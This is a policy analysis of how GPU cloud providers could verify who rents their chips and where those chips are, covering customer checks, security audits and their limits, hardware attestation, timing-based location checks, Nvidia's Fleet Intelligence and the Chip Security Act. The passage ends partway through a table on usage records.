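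The government would have received an attestation about the checks themselves. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), every provider would certify its programme each year and attest that it had reviewed and updated the programme. It would also report how many foreign accounts belonged to customers it could not verify, and what it planned to do about them. That number would be useful to a regulator, and no click-through certificate includes anything similar.

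The required information did not include the customer's ultimate parent or the parent's headquarters. The Shanghai company with a 24% stake might have been identified under the "substantial control" part of the definition, but a provider that checked only ownership percentages would have missed it. The proposal would therefore have been a good start on enforcing the remote-access rule, but not enough by itself.

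AGORA lists the proposal as not enacted, although Gibson Dunn had expected a final rule within months. President Trump revoked the order on AI training in January 2025. The government has since relied on the licence conditions that Morgan Lewis describes and on the November rule's general duty of due diligence. A cloud provider that wants a list of what to collect could reasonably use the 2024 proposal and add a question about the customer's ultimate parent.

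### Egan and Heim's case for checking the largest users

The 2024 proposal covered every foreign account, including free trials. In 2023, Egan and Heim had argued for thorough checks on only the few customers that use enough computing power to train a frontier AI model. They suggested starting at the amount used for models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. At the time, only a handful of models would have reached that amount.

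Egan and Heim's threshold is a total number of operations, which a cloud can calculate from its billing records. Unlike BIS's limit, a total depends on how long a rental lasts. For example, 700 H100s rented for three years provide about 110 times as much computing as 1,000 rented for a week. But nobody knows the final total at the start, so they propose warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the KYC check would lose access.

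The cloud provider would verify the customer and its owners, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Signs of high risk could include an owner based in a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need. The government could then decide which customers to restrict. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because it might push them to develop their own chips or find computing power elsewhere.

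Egan and Heim's argument is strongest on what the government would learn from such checks. Without them, officials would not know which companies were renting enough to matter, and could only ignore the problem or restrict everyone. The weak point is enforcement, because the scheme depends on clouds reporting their best customers. Their own banking example is discouraging. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. This may also explain why a line about penalties in an email had no effect on company sellers, since a fine that a competitor has just paid is more persuasive than a warning.

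### Cost, privacy and resellers

The obvious objection is cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. They reply that a high threshold would affect only a few customers of a few large companies. This argument is weaker for small neoclouds under the November rule, whose limit is only about 760 H100s. But at the $4.39 an hour that Runpod charged for each SXM version in July, 760 H100s would cost about $2.4 million a month, and a cloud can afford several days of a compliance officer's time for a customer of that size. Checking everyone who rents one GPU for an afternoon is much harder to justify. The 2024 proposal partly addressed the cost by letting the government exempt providers with good programmes for deterring abuse.

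Egan and Heim respond to privacy concerns by arguing that a cloud would not need to look at customers' code or data, because it already has the billing information. This addresses the worry about trade secrets, but the cloud would still have to keep a file of passports and home addresses. Edgevana says it encrypts this information and audits every access to it, and the 2024 proposal would have required clouds to restrict who could see it. A thief could still do a lot of damage with such a file, so a cloud should delete what it no longer needs. Some signs of high risk would also apply to innocent people. One of Egan and Heim's examples is a director with a current affiliation to a research institution in a country of concern, which would include many ordinary academics. Such a tie may justify asking the customer about it, but it's a poor reason to refuse them service.

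Customers can also split an order among several clouds to stay below a threshold. Egan and Heim compare this to "structuring", the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid a $10,000 reporting limit, which the US government later made a crime. They suggest that clouds share information about customers, though competition law may limit this. Clouds could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. To catch a buyer who used a different shell company at each cloud, they would also have to identify the companies' owners correctly and compare them.

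Resellers are the hardest problem because the cloud provider's customer is not the user. Under the 2024 proposal, an American provider would have had to ensure that its foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes, and to give the government copies within 10 days of a request. If a reseller failed to maintain a programme and did not fix the problem, the provider would have had to close its account within 30 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule covers both direct and indirect access to computing power, so a cloud provider can't avoid the limit just by selling through a broker.

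Yet a reseller's KYC file is another attestation the cloud must rely on, and it comes from a company whose business may depend on not disclosing its customers. Egan and Heim propose that the cloud look into companies that sublet the computing power where this is relevant. It is nearly always relevant for a cluster above the BIS limit. If the broker in the Johor example had rented the 1,000 H100s and sublet them to the startup, the cloud should have asked for both companies' ownership documents.

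## What security audits and certificates cover

A lender or chip supplier that doesn't want to rely on a cloud's own KYC files may ask whether an outsider has examined the company. GPU clouds usually respond with a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or, for US government work, a FedRAMP authorization. For each of these, an independent assessor has looked at how the company protects its systems and data, which has little to do with who its customers are.

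### Inside a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria for SOC 2 and groups them into the five categories named in the title of its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) explains that only security is compulsory. The British IT company ANS (2024), for example, published a report in which its auditor examined one named system against the security criteria alone.

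The company's management decides what the audit covers. Under the AICPA criteria, the audit can cover an entire company, a division, a single function or a particular type of information. A cloud provider with data centres in Johor and Jakarta could therefore obtain a report on only its Johor site and display the logo on a website that sells capacity at both.

Management also chooses how to treat suppliers. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) describes two options, the inclusive method and the carve-out method. Under the carve-out method, the auditor does not test the supplier's controls. If the GPU cloud in the Johor example carves out its landlord, its report will not include tests of the landlord's door checks, so a careful reader would also need the landlord's report.

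Management then writes a description of the system and a statement that the description is accurate and the controls work. An independent accounting firm tests that statement. For a Type I report, the auditor considers whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests how they worked over a period, typically six or 12 months, according to the audit firm Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*. To test a rule that departing employees lose their access, for instance, the auditor might pick some names from a list of leavers and check when the company closed each account. A Type II report describes these tests and their results, which makes it far more informative than the SOC 2 logo.

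A SOC 2 auditor's opinion is narrow. Keiter's *What you need to know about the auditor opinion in SOC 2* gives a sample in which the auditor of an imaginary company concludes that its controls operated effectively for a year, to provide "reasonable assurance that Database Land's service commitments and system requirements were achieved". Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, not a guarantee. The service commitments are the company's own promises to its customers, such as encrypted storage. If a cloud provider has never promised to investigate who owns its customers, the auditor has no such commitment to test.

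If the audit period ended on 30 November 2026, the report covers none of the Singapore startup's rental, which began the next day.

Vendors often advertise "SOC 2 compliance". But examiners never use the term "compliance" in SOC 2 work, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP

ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, requires a company to decide which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assess the risks to its information, choose controls and check regularly that they work. The company must also state which of the standard's 93 controls it has left out and why. An outside certification body first reviews the company's documents and then examines what the company does in practice. If satisfied, it issues a certificate for three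 years and returns for shorter audits, usually once a year.

The certificate is usually a page or two long. It identifies the company, the activities and often the sites, but doesn't include the test results found in a SOC 2 report. Anyone relying on the certificate should at least compare the address on it with that of the servers.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security requirements for cloud services that US agencies use. Its controls come from a catalogue that a US standards agency publishes, and its main levels are Low, Moderate and High, depending on how much harm a breach could do. In the established process, the cloud company marks out the boundary of its service, an independent assessor tests the controls inside it, and a government official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The company then reports on its security regularly and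 undergoes a new assessment every year. (FedRAMP began overhauling this process in 2025, to make more use of automated evidence.)

BIS once planned to use FedRAMP in export control. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, data centres seeking advance approval would have had to meet FedRAMP's High level for chips and data security, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS listed ownership, supply chains and personnel separately, so it evidently didn't think a FedRAMP assessment would be enough.

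| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 27001 | FedRAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the criteria | AICPA | ISO and the IEC | The US government |
| Who chooses the scope | The cloud's management | The cloud's management | The cloud, with government review |
| What the assessor tests | Whether controls are well designed and worked | Whether the management system meets the standard | Whether the required controls are in place |
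| Period | Typically six or 12 months | Three years, with yearly audits | Continuing, with yearly assessments |
| Result | An accountant's opinion and test results | A certificate | A government decision to accept the risk |
| Names commercial customers | No | No | No |

### What an auditor could say about customers

A Type II report has three main parts: the description of the system, management's statement, and the auditor's opinion with the tests. None of these is a list of customers. The security criteria come closest to covering customer identity when they require a company to register and authorize outside users before issuing credentials. A cloud provider can do that with an email address and a payment method, without learning who the customer's ultimate parent is. ISO 27001 has a control on legal duties relevant to information security, but interpreting it to include the remote-access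 rule would be a stretch. FedRAMP's public listing names the agencies that have authorized a service but not the service's other customers.

The audits reveal even less about what customers compute. An auditor testing confidentiality checks that the cloud's staff can't casually look at customers' data. The better a cloud does on that test, the less its staff should know about the models its customers are training.

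An auditor could attest to much more if the cloud provider put its export-control procedures in scope. For example, the provider could add criteria to its SOC 2 examination, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2 Report* (2023) does with the Alliance's list of cloud controls. The provider could add a rule that staff must identify a customer's ultimate parent from documents before renting that customer more than 50 H100s. The auditor could then give an opinion on whether staff followed the rule all year, but would not be vouching for any particular customer.

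Accountants can also report on compliance with a law. AICPA's *Attest Engagements* (2016), an older version of the profession's standards, lists compliance with laws and regulations as a possible subject, and the current standards still have a section on compliance. An accountant could in principle examine whether a cloud provider supplied more than 12 million TPP to companies tied to D:5 or Macau without a licence. Firms might hesitate to do so while it is unclear how to add up several customers' capacity under the rule. Their opinion also would not bind BIS.

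For a lender, an agreed-upon procedures engagement may work best. The parties that will use the report agree on a list of steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion. A lender could ask the accountant to take every customer that rented more than 500 H100s during the year, compare its declared parent with the company register and list each mismatch. The disadvantage is that *AT Section 201*, a standard from the US audit regulator PCAOB, makes the parties responsible for whether the steps are sufficient. If the lender forgets to ask about voting rights, the accountant has no duty to check them.

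### What 25 files can show

Auditors rarely read every file. Suppose a cloud has a large number of customer files, 1% of them are defective, and the auditor draws 25 at random. The chance that all 25 are sound is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%, so the auditor has only about a 22% chance of drawing a defective file.

| Share of files that are defective | Chance of finding one in 25 | In 60 | In 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
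| 1% | 22% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 72% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A sample of 25 files can be enough to find a control that fails often. If staff skip the ownership check for one customer in ten, the auditor will probably notice. But if the auditor finds no defects in 25 files, that rules out only defect rates above about 11%, with 95% confidence.

Front companies are much rarer than that. In the hypothetical KYC check in the previous section, two fronts were among about 942 customers that passed. A random sample of 25 has a 5% chance of including at least one of them. Even if the sample includes one, the auditor might not object, because a front with a well-forged shareholder register has a complete file and the auditor is testing only whether the reviewer followed the procedure.

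For export control, it would be better to check every large customer and sample the rest. A cloud with 900 customers may have only a handful that rent several hundred H100s, so the auditor could spend a day on each of those, tracing its owners independently instead of checking that a box was ticked.

### When the audited company pays

For all three documents, the cloud provider normally chooses and pays its assessor. It can hire a more lenient one next year, and the assessor knows this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied how this arrangement affected pollution audits in Gujarat, India, and what happened when they changed it (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

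Gujarat required certain highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

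The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced;
- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on their accuracy.

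Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

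Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. They show that a conflict of interest can ruin an audit system with sensible rules, but not how often it affects SOC 2 reports. Gujarat's regulator trusted the audits so little that it barely reviewed them, whereas corporate buyers sometimes read a SOC 2 report and reject it. SOC 2 auditors also need an accounting licence and undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect their work. The engineers in Gujarat could compare two readings of the same pollutant, while two honest auditors might disagree about whether a security control is well designed.

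An audit of customer files would be closer to the Gujarat case. Rechecking would be easier than measuring smoke again, because a second reviewer can open the same file a week later and look up the same parent company. A group of lenders could assign auditors to cloud providers at random, pay them a fixed fee from a common fund, and have another firm recheck every fifth file. The lenders would be wise to adopt the whole design, because the Gujarat study tested it as a package and could not show which part had the most effect. Random assignment without rechecks, for example, would still let a cloud provider secretly pay its auditor.

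### The dispute over Delve

Price competition has become a worry in SOC 2 as well. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy described software vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours and refer customers to accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. One examiner said that some firms' reports were identical except for the client's logo. The accountants quoted compete with these firms, so they have an interest in criticizing them. But it is plausible that quality suffers, as they explain, because an auditor in a hurry may ask the client whether a control works and write down the answer.

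A month later, anonymous customers of Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, made much more serious accusations. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company wrote auditors' conclusions in advance, supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened, and relied on audit firms that approved the results without real checks. The post also alleged that Delve's platform offered one customer a web page listing security measures before that customer had done any of the work. The customer says it paid $6,000, after an opening offer of $15,000, for a package that included ISO 27001. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group examined 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and claimed that 493 were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors.

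Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve does not issue reports, that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also says that Delve's templates are starting points that customers must review and change, and that reports naturally overlap when many companies adopt the same controls. According to Infinity Compliance, the founders later said that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen internal data and mixed it with fabricated claims. They also offered customers free re-audits. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients announced they were moving to other platforms.

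Delve's argument about standard controls is reasonable for company policies, since two small clouds may well have the same password policy and describe it in the same words. It is less convincing as an explanation for their auditors finding the same risks, drawing the same number of samples and making the same mistakes in writing up the tests, if that is what the leaked reports contain.

In May 2026, AICPA advised peer reviewers who see signs of elevated risk to compare several of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, often about five, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the auditor did not adapt them to each client, the work does not meet professional standards. A lender that finances several clouds can make the same comparison with the reports it already has. It should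 also look for tests that mention GPU servers, since a report generic enough to fit a payroll company is unlikely to reflect much work in the data hall.

### Evidence that depends on ordinary controls

A sound Type II report can give good grounds for believing that the company gives staff individual accounts, closes the accounts of people who leave, logs what administrators do, and limits who can change the logs. Much of a cloud's other evidence depends on these controls. For example, the cloud in Johor might tell BIS that it checked the startup's parent company on 28 November, before the rental began. A dated approval in the customer's file would be strong evidence of that check only if nobody, including salespeople, could have added it afterwards.

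The same is true of billing records and usage logs, which can show how much computing power each customer had. An investigator would want to know whether an employee could have changed the startup's recorded 1,000 GPUs to 700. An auditor who has tested access to the billing system can help answer that, if the system was in scope. Anyone relying on the report should check this in the system description, because a cloud can get a clean report on its GPU servers even if no auditor has examined the shared spreadsheet where it keeps its customer files.

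## Checks on the chip and its location

Recent data-centre GPUs can produce reports, signed with the chip's own key, that identify the hardware a customer is renting. These reports are much harder to alter than a customer file, which an employee can edit. The time a chip takes to reply to a message can also show roughly where it is.

### How a chip proves what it is

Hardware attestation relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key produces signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. For a recent Nvidia GPU such as the H100, the process has five steps:

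1. During manufacture, the chip receives its own private key, which ordinary software can't read. Nvidia issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
2. The customer's software sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip collects measurements of its firmware and settings. A measurement is a short digital fingerprint, and changing a single character of the firmware produces a different one.
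4. The chip puts the measurements and the random number into a report and signs it.
5. The customer's software checks the signature, traces the certificate back to Nvidia and confirms that Nvidia hasn't revoked it. It then compares the measurements with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for approved firmware.

The challenge stops a dishonest cloud from saving a good report and sending it again after changing the firmware. The reference values are just as necessary, because a genuine chip running tampered firmware can still sign a report.

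A valid report shows that a genuine chip in a known state answered after the customer sent the challenge. Since every chip has its own key, 1,000 reports from 1,000 different keys would also show the startup in the Johor example that its GPU cloud has as many H100s as it is charging for. A chip in a known state can still be unsafe. If someone finds a flaw in approved firmware, chips running it will keep passing until Nvidia withdraws the reference values.

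The attestation report doesn't show who is logged in, who pays, what the work is for or where the chip is. The same H100 would produce an equally valid report in Shenzhen. Researchers have published physical attacks that defeat attestation on some servers, so a report is weaker evidence when the party under suspicion has possession of the machine.

Everyone who relies on these reports has to trust Nvidia, which issues both the certificates and the reference values. That is reasonable for a startup checking its cloud provider, because Nvidia has little to gain from vouching for a counterfeit. A regulator using the reports to police Nvidia's sales has more reason to want a third party involved.

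### Confidential computing and what it hides

On an ordinary rented server, the cloud provider controls the software that divides the machine among customers, so an administrator with enough access could copy a customer's data out of memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this. The server's main processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), the GPU blocks outside access to its own memory, and data moving between the two is encrypted.

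Hardware attestation lets the customer check whether this protection is switched on. The customer's software requests signed reports from the processor and the GPU, and releases the decryption key for its data only if both pass. A hospital can then process patient records on a machine whose owner it doesn't fully trust, and an AI developer can run a secret model in someone else's building.

The cloud provider can still bill for GPU time and see how much data goes in and out, but it can no longer look at the programs or the data, even when it has a good reason to.

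This makes little difference to most of the remote-access rule, but it matters for the recommender-system exemption. If a Chinese company relying on the exemption uses confidential computing, the provider can't look inside the machines for signs of other work. The provider could reasonably refuse to offer confidential computing to such a customer, or insist on other evidence of how the machines are used.

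BIS would probably struggle to treat a standard security product as self-blinding. But a provider would find it much harder to defend switching the feature on for one customer after hearing awkward rumours about that customer.

### Timing a chip's replies

To check a chip's location, a landmark (a server at a known place) sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. In general, the maximum distance in kilometres is 100 times the round-trip time in ms.

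Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Johor, so a signal through fibre takes at least 26 ms to get there and back. A chip that responds to a Johor landmark in 2 ms must be within 200 km of it, so it can't be in Shenzhen. Even a radio link, whose signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, would take about 17 ms.

The table applies the fibre speed to three other places: Singapore, Kuala Lumpur (about 300 km from Johor) and Jakarta (about 900 km).

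| Fastest reply to a Johor landmark | Maximum distance | Ruled out | Still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 ms | 50 km | Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, Shenzhen | Singapore |
| 5 ms | 500 km | Jakarta, Shenzhen | Singapore, Kuala Lumpur |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Shenzhen | Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | None of the four | All four |

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far from the landmark. A chip that takes 40 ms to reply could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor, behind a busy firewall or on a network that sends its traffic through a distant exchange. The landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, since congestion only adds time. A smuggler can also add time, which hides how close a chip is to a landmark in Hong Kong but can't make it seem close to one in Johor. A sensible rule would therefore require each chip to show that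 it is near an approved landmark, and treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

The signature links the reply to a particular chip. Without it, a laptop in Johor could answer on behalf of a GPU in Shenzhen. But if a chip needs 10 ms to sign, the maximum distance grows by 1,000 km. For a chip in Johor, the check can then still rule out Shenzhen but not Jakarta. The landmark could subtract the signing time, provided that nobody can make the chip sign faster.

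How quickly a chip must reply also depends on its distance from the nearest forbidden place. Fuzhou, in mainland China, is about 250 km from Taipei, so a chip in Taipei would have to reply to a local landmark within 2.5 ms to rule out Fuzhou.

### How accurate the timing is

Network researchers tested this idea long before anyone proposed it for AI chips. In *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2006), Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues combined delays from many landmarks to estimate the positions of computers whose locations they already knew. Their median error was below 25 km in Western Europe and below 100 km in the United States.

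A later test is closer to the export-control problem, because some of the companies involved had apparently misstated where their machines were. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018) timed replies from 2,269 servers that seven proxy services advertised as being in particular countries. About a third were definitely elsewhere, and another third might have been. Timing can evidently catch false location claims, but it left many cases undecided.

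*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is probably the most thorough assessment for AI chips. CSET puts the accuracy of the method at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to tell Malaysia from Singapore, since Johor Bahru in Malaysia is only about 20 km from the middle of Singapore. The method also can't reliably distinguish between nearby data centres.

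In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report. The researchers compared five kinds of method, including video inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning, and judged that only timing and physical inspections were currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They also modelled costs in more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did.

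CSET nevertheless warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Feldgoise expects the checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. The checks could also produce too many leads. If BIS monitored 100,000 chips and ordinary network faults caused 1% of them to fail the test each month, it would have to sort through 1,000 false alarms a month.

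### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. A data-centre operator installs a small program, or agent, on each server. According to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, the agent sends readings on the GPUs' power, temperature, performance, health and configuration to Nvidia's cloud. The operator sees the results on a dashboard, which Nvidia says can group machines into zones by physical or cloud location.

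The service can also check GPUs' integrity through hardware attestation, but only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That includes the B300 but not the H100, which belongs to the older Hopper generation. The H100 can sign reports for confidential computing, so the startup could still check its 1,000 rented chips with other software if the cloud made that feature available.

Fleet Intelligence estimates location by combining the agent's data with communication delays and other technical measurements, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* describes the inputs as network data and system configuration, with no satellite positioning. Communication delays are more reliable than system configuration, because an operator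 can change a server's configuration in a few minutes but can't make a signal from Shenzhen reach Johor any faster.

Fleet Intelligence was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The service is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia also said it would continue its own checks at customers' sites.

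Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date or list of chips, and didn't say what would happen to a cloud that refused. Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, but didn't say whether BIS would receive the data at other times. If BIS doesn't, a cloud would hold its location record and show it on request, much as it does with its other compliance documents, although the data would at least come from Nvidia's system.

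Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times as many as Fleet Intelligence now covers. The chips it covers are probably not the ones to worry about, because a company that planned to divert its GPUs had no reason to install optional tracking software.

A requirement would bring in more reluctant companies, but it works only if somebody notices when a chip is missing. A GPU that goes straight from a reseller's warehouse to Shenzhen may never run the agent. Noticing its absence requires a list of every chip sold and where it should be. Nvidia knows what it sold, but often not where the chips went next. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several changes of owner.

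Companies that want chips have good reason to cooperate. International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that it would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Richard Rudometkin, its vice president of global sales, also worried about "vilifying an entire region" and said that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance. The GPU cloud in Johor is in much the same position. It may consider the software a minor burden if it helps secure the next delivery, although its existing customers gain little from it.

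### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make location checks a legal requirement through the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 and a House committee approved in March 2026. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill by 9 December. The bill was not yet law, but Congress was expected to pass it within days.

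*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would add the Act to the defence bill and contains a detailed version of its text. Under that version, the Commerce Secretary would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo.

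Despite the name, a chip security mechanism need not involve the chip. The June text accepts:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for;
- timing checks through a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that the Secretary considers convincing enough.

A US-headquartered company or its subsidiary could make the attestations, but only if it kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. Others could do so only if the Secretary judged them reliable. An American cloud company with a data centre in Johor might therefore satisfy the law with a signed statement, while a Malaysian competitor might have to install tracking software or accept audits. The Secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

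The final rule could require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, after a reasonable time to repair any fault. The Secretary could also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. This would be close to the list CSET recommends, but the June text makes it optional.

A fairly small team would handle the extra work. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated in May that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. If those employees also had to sort through 1,000 network faults a month, each would have 100.

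The timetable has drawn criticism too. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, points out that the 2025 bill would have required the first mechanisms within 180 days. The March 2026 version allowed a year, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman would also prefer random inspections to "periodic" ones, so that owners can't prepare for them. Both complaints seem fair, although a year is not long to write a rule, build landmark servers and test the system in dozens of countries.

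### Objections on security, privacy and sovereignty

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, argued in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do it. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that Foster told the magazine they never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia has since announced that it will require a location tool for a whole class of customers, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. This does not show that tracking would work against a determined smuggler, and Nvidia would not say whether Fleet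 Intelligence could prevent smuggling when Reuters asked.

**Security.** In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a strong argument against remote shutdown, but a much weaker one against timing a chip's replies, which gives nobody control over the chip. The June text doesn't direct the Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing (limiting where a chip will work) or changes to the hardware. Some risk remains, because an agent that runs on every server and sends data outside gives attackers one more program to target.

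**Privacy.** Power and performance readings can reveal how busy a cloud is, which its competitors and suppliers would like to know. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so customers can inspect what it collects, and Converge Digest describes the data collection as read-only. But neither safeguard limits what Nvidia can learn from the data it receives, and Nvidia decides which clouds get its scarcest chips. CSET's proposal deals with this better, because an independent organisation certified by BIS would run the servers that time the replies and collect the reports. A location check also needs much less data than Fleet Intelligence gathers, since the test itself requires only a chip's identity and reply time.

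A government might object to an American company or agency keeping a live map of computers in its territory, particularly if its own ministries use them. The June text would require the rules to specify how they apply in countries with data-localization or privacy laws, and to be flexible where necessary. A landmark inside Malaysia, run by an organisation that both governments trusted, could be set up to report only whether a chip had passed, though that would not satisfy every government. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's opposition as Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the defence bill. But countries that host data centres for foreign customers have a stronger claim than China to be consulted, because the checks would take place in their territory.

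### The right place and the wrong user

Suppose the GPU cloud in Johor adopts every check in this section, and all 1,000 H100s return valid reports, run current firmware, and respond to a nearby landmark in 1 ms. These results are good evidence that nobody has smuggled the chips to China. But if a company headquartered in Shanghai owns the startup's holding company, the cloud could pass every check and still be breaking the remote-access rule.

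The June version of the Chip Security Act has the same limit. It directs the Commerce Secretary to study ways of detecting whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows concerns only diversion to a destination of concern. A Chinese customer who logs in from abroad doesn't move any chips, so the requirement wouldn't apply. Better location checks could make renting more attractive to Chinese companies by making smuggling riskier.

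Nvidia appears to recognise that it needs to know who uses its chips as well as where they are. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that neoclouds must now tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia has not published this requirement and declined to comment on it. A customer list from the Johor cloud would presumably include the Singapore startup, but Nvidia would still have to find out who owns it.

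## What usage records reveal about the work being done

Knowing that the startup's 1,000 H100s are genuine and still in Johor would not show what the startup runs on them. The closest evidence is in the records the GPU cloud already keeps for billing and maintenance.

### What the provider sees

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies' role in AI regulation, draws on interviews with six commercial providers, large and small. These providers often already collected technical data on clusters and individual servers to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Heim and Egan note that customers don't usually share an AI chip, so readings from one chip normally describe one customer's work.

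| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts and logins | Which credentials were active, and when | Who was using them, and for whom |
| Chip-hours | How much computing the customer paid for | Whether it went to one project or fifty |
| The order | How many chips, and how closely connected | What they compute |
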